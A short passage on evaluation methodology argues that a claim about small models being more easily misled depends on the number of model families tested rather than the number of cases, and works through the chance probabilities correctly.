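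Testing 400 cases gives a fairly precise comparison of two particular models, but a claim about small models in general depends on how many model families show the same pattern, and adding cases can't make up for having too few families. Suppose size made no difference, and in each family the smaller and larger models were equally likely to appear more easily misled. The smaller model would then appear more easily misled in both of two families a quarter of the time, and in all of five families about once in 32 times.
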